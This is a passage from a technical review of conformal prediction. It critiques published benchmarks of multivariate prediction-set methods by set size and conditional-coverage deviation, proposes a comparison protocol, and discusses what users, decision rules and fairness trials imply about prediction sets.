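The comparison also depends on the target coverage, and results at a 90% target show little of how the methods differ at 50%. At 90%, SLS and C-HDR had deviations within two points of each other on every dataset, and each had the smaller sets on three. At 50%, C-HDR's deviation ranged from 7 to 22 points and SLS's from 2 to 8. On casp at the 50% target, SLS had a deviation of 3 points and a root volume of 0.60, while C-HDR had 11 points and 0.47.

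Deviations from different studies are not comparable, even for the same method on the same data. L-CP's root volume on house was nearly the same in the ERT benchmark (1.29) and the SLS experiment (1.27), but its deviation was 5.0 points in the benchmark and about 2 in the SLS experiment. Averaged over the six datasets, the deviations were 5.2 and 3.0 points. Part of the difference probably comes from the classifier used to estimate ERT, since a weaker classifier detects less of the true deviation. The benchmark used TabICLv2, a pretrained neural network, and the SLS experiment used LightGBM. Differences in data preparation and in the treatment of failed runs may also contribute.

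### Failed runs

Some averages in the ERT benchmark do not describe any actual run. Over ten runs, C-PCP's deviation averages 11.5 points on casp, with a standard deviation of 21.9, and 12.3 points on taxi, with a standard deviation of 14.9. If 90% of test answers are covered, an L₁-ERT estimate cannot exceed 18 points, the value for a classifier that predicts every outcome correctly. Ten values between 0 and 18 points cannot have a standard deviation above 9.5, so C-PCP's test coverage must have been well below the 90% marginal target in at least one run on each dataset. The same reasoning applies to PCP on taxi.

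The casp figures are consistent with nine runs having a deviation of about 4.6 points and one having about 74. A deviation of 74 points requires a test coverage of 20% or less. Casp has more than 4,500 calibration examples, so chance cannot explain such a shortfall, and a numerical failure is much more likely. The benchmark's tables omit marginal coverage, which would have revealed the problem.

Subtracting the standard error from the mean helps to spot these cases. If one of ten runs gives an outlying high value b and the other nine all give a, the mean is a + (b−a)/10 and the standard error is (b−a)/10, so the difference is a. On house, C-PCP's root volume averages 2.05 with a standard deviation of 2.38, so its standard error is 0.75. If one run is responsible for this spread, the other nine had root volumes of about 1.30, close to CP²-PCP's 1.22.

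Braun and colleagues handled this problem in the SLS experiment by discarding extreme values, which they report never occurred with their own method. C-PCP's deviation on taxi is then about 1 point, compared with 12.3 in the ERT benchmark. Discarding the failures represents an ordinary run more fairly and, in this case, favours the competitors. But a company that deploys the method once might get a failed run. Readers need the median over runs to judge typical performance and the number of failures to judge the risk.

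### What an average over datasets conceals

Braun and colleagues summarise their benchmark by averaging over datasets, and describe C-PCP as one of the best methods for conditional coverage, with some of the largest sets. The plain average of its six deviations is 7.8 points, the third worst of the thirteen methods. Excluding casp and taxi, which had failed runs, its average over the remaining four datasets is the second best.

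They also describe MVCS as having smaller sets and less even coverage. It had the smallest sets on rf1 and the second smallest on bias, but on average it did worse than C-HDR and DR-CP on both measures. Dividing each set size by the smallest on its dataset gives MVCS an average of 1.25 over the six datasets, against 1.21 for C-HDR and 1.13 for DR-CP. Its average deviation of 7.6 points is also higher than theirs.

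The average is similarly misleading for the plain squared-error method. Its sets average 1.72 times the smallest, but they were the smallest of all on bias and taxi and had about three times the smallest root volume on rf1 and rf2. Those last two datasets have eight outputs, and a ball is probably a poor fit for their errors.

For each dataset, the next table lists the methods that no other method matched or beat on both measures. HR is a version of the M-CP box, and HD-PCP is PCP restricted to the samples with the highest density.

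| Dataset | Undominated methods (root volume, deviation in points) |
|---|---|
| bias | squared error (1.11, 5.3), MVCS (1.16, 5.2), HR (1.21, 4.9), HD-PCP (1.24, 4.3), standardised residuals (1.25, 4.3), PCP (1.30, 4.1) |
| casp | C-HDR (1.11, 4.4), CP²-PCP (1.92, 4.0) |
| house | standardised residuals (1.01, 5.3), C-HDR (1.15, 5.0), CP²-PCP (1.22, 4.4), C-PCP (2.05, 4.4) |
| rf1 | MVCS (0.30, 10.5), standardised residuals (0.31, 7.4), CP²-PCP (0.39, 6.3) |
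| rf2 | DR-CP (0.34, 9.2), CP²-PCP (0.35, 6.9) |
| taxi | squared error (1.89, 2.7), DR-CP (2.26, 1.5), C-HDR (2.56, 1.4), L-CP (3.13, 0.6), HR (3.48, 0.6) |

Eleven of the thirteen methods appear in at least one row, and none appears in every row. After averaging over datasets, only DR-CP, C-HDR and CP²-PCP remain undominated. On the bias dataset, however, PCP had smaller sets and a smaller deviation than C-HDR, L-CP, C-PCP and CP²-PCP, the four methods that should in theory give even coverage. Choosing a method from the averaged results would therefore be a mistake for an analyst with similar data.

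An average can also depend mostly on a few datasets, which is easy to overlook. Most deviations on rf1 and rf2 are between 6 and 12 points, so these two datasets largely determine the average deviation. They differ in their input variables but have the same numbers of examples and outputs, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than two.

### Reading a plot of volume against deviation

Both teams led by Braun plot each method as a point, with size on one axis and coverage deviation on the other. One method dominates another if it is at least as good on both axes and better on at least one. Analysts can make this comparison without deciding how much evenness is worth, and changing the units of either axis doesn't affect the result. The result does depend on how they summarise volume, because the method with the smaller mean root volume can have the larger mean volume.

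Many apparent cases of dominance are too small to distinguish from estimation error. On the bias dataset, the deviations of all thirteen methods lie between 4.1 and 5.3 points. The test set has 2,326 examples, so the standard error of a single L₁-ERT estimate is about 0.6 points, and most of the reported variation between runs is about that large. Averaging over ten runs reduces the error by less than the usual factor of √10, because the runs draw their test sets from the same 7,752 examples. When two methods are tested on the same splits, the analyst should compute the difference within each split and check how much it varies, because difficult test examples affect both methods and much of their effect cancels in the difference.

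Calibration also adds error, because a threshold that is slightly off everywhere raises L₁-ERT. Averaged over calibration sets, a method with perfectly even coverage would have a true L₁-ERT of about 0.9 points with about 775 calibration examples, as in the bias dataset, and 0.3 points with about 6,100, as in the taxi dataset. L-CP's deviation of 0.6 on taxi is already close to the lowest value the design allows.

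The undominated methods among those tested form the observed frontier. A new method can dominate all of them. The true size–coverage frontier is unknown on real data, so even an undominated method may be far from it. In simulations, an analyst can compute the true frontier and measure the distance. In the two-group example, C-HDR with estimated standard deviations of 1 and 4 had a mean area of 97.5 and a deviation of 6.1 points. The true frontier has a mean area of 61.8 at that deviation, so the sets were 58% larger than necessary. At a mean area of 97.5, all 6.1 points of deviation were avoidable, because sets with perfectly even coverage need an area of only 72.3.

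Some plots join the undominated methods with straight lines. You can reach any point on such a line by choosing between the two methods at random for each input. The mean size is then the weighted average of the two sizes, and the deviation is at most the weighted average of the two deviations. On taxi, a mixture of DR-CP and L-CP with C-HDR's root volume of 2.56 would have a deviation of at most 1.2 points, slightly below C-HDR's 1.4, but the difference is well within the noise. A drawback of random switching is that each user gets the coverage of whichever method was chosen.

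Braun and colleagues label their plot with the advice that closer to (0,0) is better, which is correct in that lower values are better on both axes. But ranking methods by their distance from (0,0) fails because the distance depends on the units. On taxi, with deviation as a fraction, the squared-error method is at (1.89, 0.027) and L-CP is at (3.13, 0.006). Their distances from the origin are almost exactly their sizes, so the squared-error method is much closer. With deviation in percentage points, the methods are at (1.89, 2.7) and (3.13, 0.6), the distances are 3.3 and 3.2, and L-CP is closer.

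Dividing sizes by the smallest observed size removes the units of volume, but the analyst must still decide how a 10% increase in size compares with one point of deviation in coverage.

### Merging the two measures into one number

A single number would make it easy to rank methods and tune their settings. The most natural candidate charges a method for the volume of its set and adds a penalty λ if the set misses the answer:

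loss = |C(x)| + λ × 1{y ∉ C(x)}.

An analyst can average this loss over test examples without knowing the conditional coverage p(x). But using a single λ for all inputs amounts to targeting marginal coverage, as Bach showed, so the loss favors the global density threshold.

If all methods in a benchmark have 90% marginal coverage, the penalty term averages 0.1λ for each of them, so the loss ranks them by mean volume alone. In the two-group example with λ = 314, the value for which the marginal optimum has 90% coverage, the loss is 92.2 for the sets with 98% and 82% coverage, 103.8 for the sets with even coverage and 122.4 for the single disc. To favour even coverage, λ would have to be larger for the noisy group. With λ = 63 in the easy group and 565 in the noisy one, the even sets have a loss of 103.8 and the uneven ones 112.3. But these values of λ are the reciprocals of the highest density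 regions' thresholds, which are unknown on real data.

Model selection can introduce the same preference. To decide when to stop training SLS, Braun and colleagues rescale each version to the target marginal coverage and choose the one with the smallest average volume on validation data. If two versions differ mainly in how they distribute coverage across inputs, this rule favours the one that undercovers noisy inputs, even though the training objective is designed to reach the target coverage at every input.

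### Integrating over all coverage levels

Bach avoids choosing λ by integrating the loss over all its values. The method supplies a function g(x, y) ≤ 0, and the set for a given λ contains the answers with g(x, y) ≥ −λ. When size is volume and the output space is bounded, the integral has a simple form, up to a constant:

∫ g(x, z) dz + ½ g(x, y)².

Its expected value at x is the integral over z of [g(x, z) + ½ g(x, z)² p(z | x)], which is smallest when g = −1/p. The minimizer therefore recovers the whole conditional density. Bach obtains conditional coverage in a separate step by choosing a different λ for each input.

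A related criterion is the area under the curve of size against miscoverage. For each test example, compute the volume of the smallest set in the method's family that just contains the true answer, then average these volumes. In the notation of SLS, where G is the score, this is

E[Vol_G(G(X, Y), X)].

SLS minimises the same quantity in its warm-up phase. The quantity weights every coverage level equally, so it equals the area under the curve at each input, averaged over inputs. Braun and colleagues point out that Bach's objective also averages over all coverage levels. Computing the area requires no estimate of p(x), no classifier and no choice of groups.

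But this criterion does not measure how a method distributes coverage across inputs at the chosen target. The smallest set containing the true answer depends only on how the score orders answers at that input, and rescaling the score at an input does not change this order. DR-CP and C-HDR with the same density therefore have the same area. In the two-group example, the plain distance, the negated density and the standardised distance all have an area of 31.4, although their deviations at a 90% target are 10, 8 and 0 points. Using squares instead of discs would raise the area to 32.7. The criterion measures the shape of the sets, so it is a useful supplement to a comparison of volumes.

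It also mixes the target level with levels the user does not need. With two outputs and isotropic Gaussian noise, coverage levels above 90% contribute a third of the average area. With very heavy-tailed answers, these levels can make the average infinite even if the 90% sets are small. An analyst could restrict the average to levels near 90%, but that requires knowing which test answers lie near the 90% quantile of the score at their own input. Those quantiles are as hard to estimate as p(x).

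### Exchange rates and ways to avoid them

Another option is to score each method by its size plus a multiple of its deviation. The choice of multiplier then determines which method wins. On taxi, L-CP beats the squared-error method only when the multiplier is above 0.58 units of root volume per percentage point of deviation. In the two-group example, with size measured by mean area, equal coverage in both groups scores best at any multiplier above 2.5 units per point. At 1.5 units, the best sets have 94% and 86% coverage. Such a score is legitimate if the analyst can justify the multiplier from the application, for example from the cost of searching an extra square kilometre and the harm of an uneven error rate. The analyst should then report the multiplier with the score.

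Scores that combine size and deviation without stating an exchange rate between them still imply one. The product of the two treats a 1% change in either as equivalent. It also gives a perfect score of zero to a procedure that ignores the data and returns the whole map 90% of the time, provided the map is finite, because that procedure's deviation is zero. Adding a method's rank on size to its rank on deviation makes the result depend on which other methods are compared.

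Average log volume does not reward uneven coverage in the two-group example, where the distributions differ only in scale, but it can when they also differ in shape.

An analyst can avoid deciding how much extra volume better conditional coverage is worth by comparing set sizes only among methods whose conditional coverage deviates from the target by similar amounts. One way is to cap the deviation and choose the method with the smallest sets among those within the cap.

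| Dataset | Cap on deviation | Smallest sets under the cap | Root volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| house | 5.5 points | Standardised residuals | 1.01 |
| house | 5 points | C-HDR | 1.15 |
| house | 4.5 points | CP²-PCP | 1.22 |
| taxi | 3 points | Squared error | 1.89 |
| taxi | 2 points | DR-CP | 2.26 |
| taxi | 1 point | L-CP | 3.13 |

Choosing the cap still takes judgement, but it concerns only one quantity, and users can often say how much unevenness they can tolerate. The analyst should fix the cap before seeing the results. Moving it slightly past a method's estimate can change the winner, so the analyst should point out any methods within two standard errors of the cap. All methods also need the same classifier and test data, since a weak classifier might miss a method's failures and let it pass.

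Alternatively, the analyst can raise each method's coverage level until its worst group reaches the target, then compare set sizes. In the two-group example, sets with even coverage across the groups then have a mean area of 72.3. The global density threshold must cover 98.9% of the easy group to reach 90% in the noisy one, which raises its mean area from 60.8 to 79.2. The single disc has an area of 130.2. The global threshold therefore gives the smallest sets at equal marginal coverage but not at equal worst-group coverage. This comparison requires named groups and separate data for choosing the level, because choosing it on the test set would overstate the worst group's coverage.

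### A protocol for comparing methods

The following steps address the problems found in the published comparisons.

1. **Fix the questions in advance.** Choose the target coverage, the groups of interest and any cap on the deviation before running the methods. If users will need sets at several levels, test each level.
2. **Use the same base model and the same splits.** Differences then come from the score. If a method must train its own model, present the result as a comparison of complete procedures, and also apply a simple score, such as the length of the error vector, to that model's predictions. This shows how much of the advantage comes from the model.
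3. **Check marginal coverage in every run.** With n calibration and m test examples and a 90% target, coverage on the test set has a standard deviation of about 0.3 × √(1/n + 1/m). For bias in the ERT benchmark, this is 1.2 points. A run at 85% is then a warning sign, and a run at 20% is a failure that the analyst should investigate and report.
4. **Report two summaries of volume.** Mean volume and mean log volume are a useful pair because they often react differently when coverage moves from noisy inputs to easy ones. If one method has smaller sets by both, its advantage probably does not depend on the summary. State the share of empty and infinite sets as well.
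5. **Estimate L₁-ERT with one strong classifier for all methods, and give the under-coverage part.** If marginal coverage is 92% and the true deviation is 4 points, under-coverage accounts for 1 point and over-coverage for 3. When marginal coverage is exactly on target, give the under-coverage part of L₂-ERT instead, since the two parts of L₁-ERT are then equal.
6. **Add one measure of the worst-covered group.** Coverage in a named group is easiest to interpret. If there are no natural groups, use WSC with separate data for finding the slab and measuring its coverage. If the same data must serve for both, simulate a baseline by replacing each outcome with an independent draw that has the method's marginal coverage, and repeat the search. On taxi, the four methods with deviations below 1 point had WSC values between 86.2% and 87.2%, so a value in that range is no evidence of a serious failure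 there.
7. **Repeat the whole procedure, including training and calibration.** Report the median over runs, the spread and the number of failed runs. Compare two methods by their differences on the same splits.
8. **Publish the results for each dataset.** For each pair of methods, count how often one is better on both measures and how often they trade one for the other. In the ERT benchmark, C-HDR had more even coverage and larger sets than DR-CP on four datasets, was better on both measures on casp and worse on both on bias.

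## What a person relying on a prediction set may infer

Suppose a taxi driver sees one passenger's details and a shaded region of the map labelled "90%". The label describes how often the procedure that drew the region succeeds on average across passengers. Marginal coverage alone allows any probability, even zero, that the region contains this passenger's destination, because the guarantee can still hold if a tenth of passengers get regions that always miss.

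People often misread a conformal set as describing the uncertainty of an individual case. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, found applied papers that describe conformal sets as "personalized" or "individualized" uncertainty. They compare this to the mistake of reading a 95% confidence interval as having a 95% chance of containing the true value.

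### What the label permits the user to believe

Suppose the driver bets 9 dollars to win 1 that the region contains the drop-off point. In the earlier example, where coverage is 95% by day and 70% at night, a driver who takes this bet on every trip breaks even on average, while one who works only at night loses an average of 2 dollars per trip. Marginal coverage therefore supports 90% confidence in the region for someone who takes trips as they come, but not once that person selects trips or knows something about them.

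With conditional coverage, the bet would be fair at every input, and so for any selection of trips based on the recorded inputs. It would still not be fair for a driver who has information the model lacks. Suppose a quarter of the passengers with these inputs carry a suitcase, which the data do not record, and the region covers 72% of their destinations and 96% of the others. Conditional coverage is exactly 90%, but a driver who sees a suitcase should put the chance that the region contains the destination at 72%. Hullman and colleagues point out that organisations often keep a human in the process because they expect that person to have such private information.

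Neither kind of coverage describes where in the region the answer is likely to be. For round Gaussian errors, the inner half of a 90% disc's area contains the answer 68% of the time and the outer half 22%. With another score or a poor model, the most likely answers could be near the edge. Two people can make different decisions from the same set because they fill this gap differently. Hullman and colleagues list several ways people might do so, such as treating all answers in the set as equally likely or using the set only to check a judgement they have already made.

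### Inputs unlike the calibration data

Marginal and conditional coverage both refer to the population that supplied the calibration data. If night rides rise from 20% to 50% of trips and nothing else changes, marginal coverage in the example falls from 90% to 82.5%. Sets with 90% conditional coverage at every input would keep 90% marginal coverage, because their average coverage doesn't depend on the mix of inputs. This is a practical advantage of even coverage, separate from fairness.

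The advantage disappears when the distribution of answers at a given input changes. If roadworks double the standard deviation of the errors at every input, discs that used to cover 90% of drop-off points cover 44%. Conditional coverage also guarantees nothing for a new suburb with no pick-ups in the calibration population. Hullman and colleagues mention two kinds of remedy. The analyst can reweight the calibration data if they know how the population has shifted, or use online methods that adjust the threshold after recent misses. Online methods need the true answers to arrive soon after the predictions, as they do for taxis but often not for patients.

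A decision can also cause the shift. A set for a patient's blood pressure, calibrated on untreated patients, does not apply once the doctor prescribes a drug. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) therefore uses a separate set C(x, a) for each possible action a.

### What the size of a set reveals

A small region alone doesn't show that the passenger is easy to predict. The table shows five situations with two outputs and round Gaussian noise that produce only two different discs. In each situation, the input is too rare to affect the threshold much.

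| Disc area (km²) | True σ (km) | Reason for the size | Coverage at this input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14.5 | 1 | Low noise | 90% |
| 14.5 | 3 | Model underestimates the noise | 23% |
| 130.2 | 3 | High noise | 90% |
| 130.2 | 1 | Model overestimates the noise | almost 100% |
| 130.2 | 1 | Prediction is about 5 km off, and the disc is large enough to compensate | 90% |

The user cannot tell the first two rows apart by looking at the set alone, nor the last three. Outcomes for similar trips outside the calibration set can help distinguish them. Among 30 such trips, the small disc should cover about 27 drop-off points in the first case and 7 in the second. Distinguishing 90% coverage from almost 100% is harder, because a method with 90% coverage has a 4% chance of no misses in 30 trips.

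An analyst cannot tell the third row from the fifth by coverage, but can by looking at the errors. With real noise they scatter around zero, while in the fifth row they average about 5 km in one direction. This check fails if the model is off in a different direction for each of the similar trips. The analyst then has to test whether a better model or an additional input reduces the errors. "Noise" always means the variation that remains once the recorded inputs are known, so knowing about the suitcase as well might make a large region small.

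Retraining the model provides another check, since methods that estimate local noise can vary between runs. Min and colleagues note that an analyst who reports only a favourable run gets shorter intervals without using more information about the task. If a patient's interval is 8 units long after one run and 20 after the next, the shorter interval is poor evidence that the case is easy.

### Which misses can be pooled

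Small average volume is the right aim when all the sets share one budget and every miss is equally bad. Consider a weather service that recovers the instruments its balloons drop. Landing errors have a standard deviation of 1 km on calm days and 3 km on windy ones, the two are equally common, and the service can search an average of 72.3 km² per balloon. With 90% coverage on both kinds of day, it recovers 900 of every 1,000 instruments. With a global density threshold and the same budget, it recovers 931, covering 98.6% of landings on calm days and 87.5% on windy ones. It doesn't matter which instruments are lost, so even coverage would lose 31 more per 1,000 for no benefit.

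Now suppose that a launch operator closes an area before a rocket stage falls, and that a rule limits the chance of debris landing outside it to 10% for each launch (real limits are far stricter). The sets with the smallest average area at 90% marginal coverage miss 18% of the time on windy days, so the windy-day launches, which are half of the total, break the rule. The 2% miss rate on calm days does not reduce the risk to people who live under a windy-day flight path. *Fair Conformal Classification via Learning Representation-Based Groups* (2026) similarly calls the marginal guarantee insufficient when misses fall disproportionately on people with certain features.

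Whether smaller regions justify uneven coverage depends mainly on whether the gains and losses reach the same people. If every taxi driver worked equal numbers of day and night shifts, the differences in coverage would average out for each driver, and all might prefer the smaller regions. The differences would not average out if drivers worked fixed shifts. Equalizing coverage also makes the sets larger for the people it protects, by about a third in the two-group example, and perhaps less useful to them.

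### Choosing an action

Decision theory judges a prediction set by the consequences of acting on it, rather than by its volume and conditional coverage. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) study a cautious user who chooses an action and a utility level ν(x) for each input x. The action must reach that level with probability at least 1−α, averaged over inputs, and the user wants the average ν(x) to be as high as possible. If this user sees only the set and knows only that its marginal coverage is at least 1−α, with α below one half, the best policy against the least favourable distribution is the max–min rule, which picks the action whose lowest utility over the outcomes in the set is highest.

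The rule ignores outcomes outside the set, which is risky when misses are catastrophic. It also gives no sensible guidance for an empty set. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* defines the worst utility over an empty set as the highest possible utility, so the rule ranks an action with an empty set at least as high as any other.

Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, minimise expected loss instead. Let ℓ_in(a) be the largest loss of action a over answers in the set, and ℓ_out(a) the largest over answers outside it. The worst expected loss compatible with coverage 1−α is

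ℓ_in(a) + α × max(0, ℓ_out(a) − ℓ_in(a)).

For a given action, the least favourable distribution puts probability 1−α on the worst answer inside the prediction set and α on the worst answer outside it, or all the probability on the worst answer inside if no answer outside is worse. The best action minimises the expected loss under its least favourable distribution.

In one of their examples, the prediction set for a chest X-ray contains only "normal". Taking no action has a loss of 0 inside the set and up to 100 outside it, for an untreated illness. Further testing has a loss of 6 inside and at most 3 outside. The worst expected loss is 100α for no action and 6 for testing, so testing is better whenever the miss rate α exceeds 6%. Under the max–min rule, the choice is to take no action, whatever the value of α.

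This calculation requires the coverage for this particular patient. Wang and Dobriban derive the rule for sets with conditional coverage and then apply it to sets with marginal coverage. A doctor who trusts a 95% label would do nothing, but testing is the better choice if coverage for patients like this one is only 90%.

#### Why the best coverage level varies with the input

Both papers also ask which sets would serve these users best. Kiyani and colleagues define θ(x, t) as the highest utility that some action can guarantee with probability t at input x. They maximise the average of θ(X, t(X)) while the average of t(X) stays at 1−α or above. The solution is

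t*(x) = the value of t that maximises θ(x, t) + βt,

with one β for all inputs. As with the global density threshold, one number governs how coverage is spread over the inputs, but here the price of extra coverage is lost utility instead of volume.

This small example uses the utility table for X-rays. Patient A is healthy with probability 92% and otherwise has COVID-19. Patient B has pneumonia with probability 92% and otherwise has lung opacity. Patients like A and patients like B are equally common, and the target coverage is 96%.

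| Patient | Utility guaranteed with 92% coverage | Utility guaranteed with 100% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 (no action) | 4 (further testing) |
| B | 10 (antibiotics) | 7 (further testing) |

To reach 96% coverage for each patient, both sets must contain both conditions, and the guaranteed utility averages 5.5. Covering A at 92% and B at 100% also gives 96% coverage on average, but raises the average guaranteed utility to 8.5. This is because the extra coverage lowers guaranteed utility by 3 units for B, compared with 6 for A.

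But 8% of patients like A have COVID-19 and receive no treatment, and the criterion does not count how bad that is. Wang and Dobriban's version does. For each action a, let Q_t(a) be the loss that a stays within with probability t at this input, and M(a) its largest possible loss. They choose t to minimise

min over a of [t Q_t(a) + (1−t) M(a)] − βt,

again with one β for all inputs. With their high losses for untreated illness, no action at 92% coverage has a worst expected loss of 8 for patient A, against 6 for testing, so A is tested.

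Sets designed for a decision need not be small. Suppose a dispatcher wants the next car to be close to the drop-off point of the passenger from the earlier example, who is equally likely to go to either of two places 20 km apart. The smallest 90% set is two discs with a total area of 29 km². If the dispatcher applies the max–min rule to this set, she puts the car halfway between the two places and can guarantee, with 90% coverage, that it is within 12.1 km of the drop-off point. The best set for this decision is a single disc around the halfway point. Its area is about 400 km², but with it she can guarantee a distance of at most 11.3 km at the same coverage.

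#### Measured gains

Kiyani and colleagues tested their method on X-rays in four categories. A policy that treated calibrated probabilities as correct and maximised expected utility chose no action for more than 60% of COVID-19 cases. Their method reduced this to below 10% at α = 0.02, and average utility fell by less than 5%. In a film recommendation test at α = 0.05, it reduced recommendations of films the user had rated 1 or 2 by 75%, and average utility fell by 15%.

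Wang and Dobriban repeated the X-ray experiment over 20 random splits. With the original losses, their method led to fewer critical mistakes than Kiyani and colleagues' method but had a slightly higher average loss. When they multiplied the losses for severe mistakes by ten, Kiyani and colleagues' method deteriorated sharply as α grew, while their own remained stable and almost eliminated critical mistakes. In a simplified driving task, applying their action rule to ordinary conformal sets reduced losses when α was at least 0.03.

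These gains depend on the loss table, which Kiyani and colleagues drew up with AI assistance. All the experiments use only a few discrete labels. When the outcome is a vector, finding the worst loss over a region is itself an optimisation problem.

### Equal coverage or equal size

When a person makes the final choice, the effect of a prediction set depends on how they use it. In a preregistered randomised trial reported in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) found that conformal sets made people more accurate than fixed-size sets with the same coverage guarantee. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) ran trials to test whether all groups benefit equally, recruiting 600 people for three classification tasks. Participants received no set, a set calibrated with one threshold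 for everyone, a set calibrated with a separate threshold for each group, or a set from a method that fixes the average number of labels.

For each group, the researchers estimated the factor by which the sets raised the odds of a correct answer compared with no set. The disparity in the table is the largest of these factors divided by the smallest, so 1 means equal benefit. Each cell gives the result with one threshold for all groups, then with a separate threshold for each group.

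| Task and groups | Coverage gap (points) | Gap in average set size (labels) | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation from photographs, by age | 11.4, 2.6 | 0.75, 3.16 | 1.26, 1.51 |
| Occupation from biographies, by gender | 2.7, 0.0 | 0.03, 0.43 | 1.12, 1.33 |
| Emotion from speech, by gender | 3.9, 0.6 | 0.07, 0.71 | 1.01, 1.28 |

Equalising coverage increased the disparity in all three tasks. Cresswell and colleagues attribute this to set size. Groups that are harder to predict need larger sets to reach 90% coverage, and larger sets help people less. In the photograph task, group thresholds lowered the factor for older people from 1.08 to 0.91. A factor below 1 would mean that the sets did harm, but neither figure differs significantly from 1. The researchers recommend equal average set size as the standard of fairness.

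The evidence is stronger for the first half of this argument than for the second. On biographies, nearly equal set sizes did not ensure equal benefit. The method that fixes the average number of labels had a size gap of only 0.01, but its disparity was 1.34, as large as with equal coverage.

*Beyond Procedure* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to five conformal methods and four tasks by replacing the human participants with language models. In every task, disparity tended to be larger for methods with a smaller coverage gap and smaller for methods with a smaller size gap. Each trend is based on five methods. On the three original tasks, single and group thresholds ranked in the same order with language models as with people, but the magnitudes differed. On the speech task with group thresholds, one group's benefit exceeded the other's by 79% with the language model and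 by 28% with people.

A low disparity can also mean that the sets help everyone less. One method in this study limits set size directly. It had the lowest disparity on two of the four tasks, but it improved accuracy less than the other methods on all four.

Equal size has a drawback for vector answers. In the two-group example, everyone gets the same disc, which covers only 80% of answers in the noisy group. That may be acceptable if the set is a list of suggestions that an expert will check, but not if it is the area closed before a rocket stage falls. No trial has yet measured how people use prediction regions for two or more continuous outputs.

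Comparing two groups' average set sizes can also be misleading when one group has more easy cases. Suppose women get larger sets than men in both easy occupations (2.2 labels against 2.0) and hard ones (5.5 against 5.0). If 80% of the women and 30% of the men work in easy occupations, women have the smaller average overall, 2.9 labels against 4.1. *Tilted Mondrian* proposes reweighting the two groups so that they have the same distribution of chosen characteristics, such as the model's confidence, before comparing sizes, which leaves the sets themselves unchanged.

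### Keeping the set and correcting its label

An analyst can also keep the set and change its stated coverage. Braun and colleagues suggest using h(x), the coverage that the ERT classifier predicts. The night driver would then see the same region labeled "70%" instead of "90%". In the two-group example, if the labels were accurate, the analyst could keep the sets with the smallest average area and tell users whether their coverage is 98% or 82%. The doctor with the X-ray could use 1 − h(x) as the miss rate when deciding whether to test.

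This label is an estimate and lacks the finite-sample guarantee of marginal coverage. A good L₁-ERT is weak support for it, because a classifier that predicts 50% wherever the truth is 85% can have a perfect score. Before printing the labels, the analyst should check on new data that about 70% of the sets labelled 70% contain the answer. If 5% of inputs get a label near 70%, this check needs about 1,700 examples in total to reach a standard error of 5 percentage points. Passing the check is not enough, because a constant label of 90% also passes whenever marginal coverage is 90%. The L₂ or KL version of ERT helps to distinguish informative labels from a constant one.

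Errors in the estimated coverage labels matter most to users who choose between sets by those labels. If true coverage is 90% everywhere but the labels range from 84% to 96%, a user who acts only on sets labelled 95% or more will still get only 90% coverage. The classifier also returns a coverage estimate for inputs unlike its training data, with no warning that it is extrapolating. Every recalibration changes the sets, so the analyst has to estimate the labels again.

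With a corrected label, people in a poorly covered group know their risk, but the risk is no lower. An analyst who wants higher coverage for some inputs than others can use Braun and colleagues' ERT, which also works with a target that varies with the input. For example, the analyst could set a target of 95% for patients whose illness would be dangerous if untreated and 85% for the rest, then measure how far the sets' coverage deviates from those targets.
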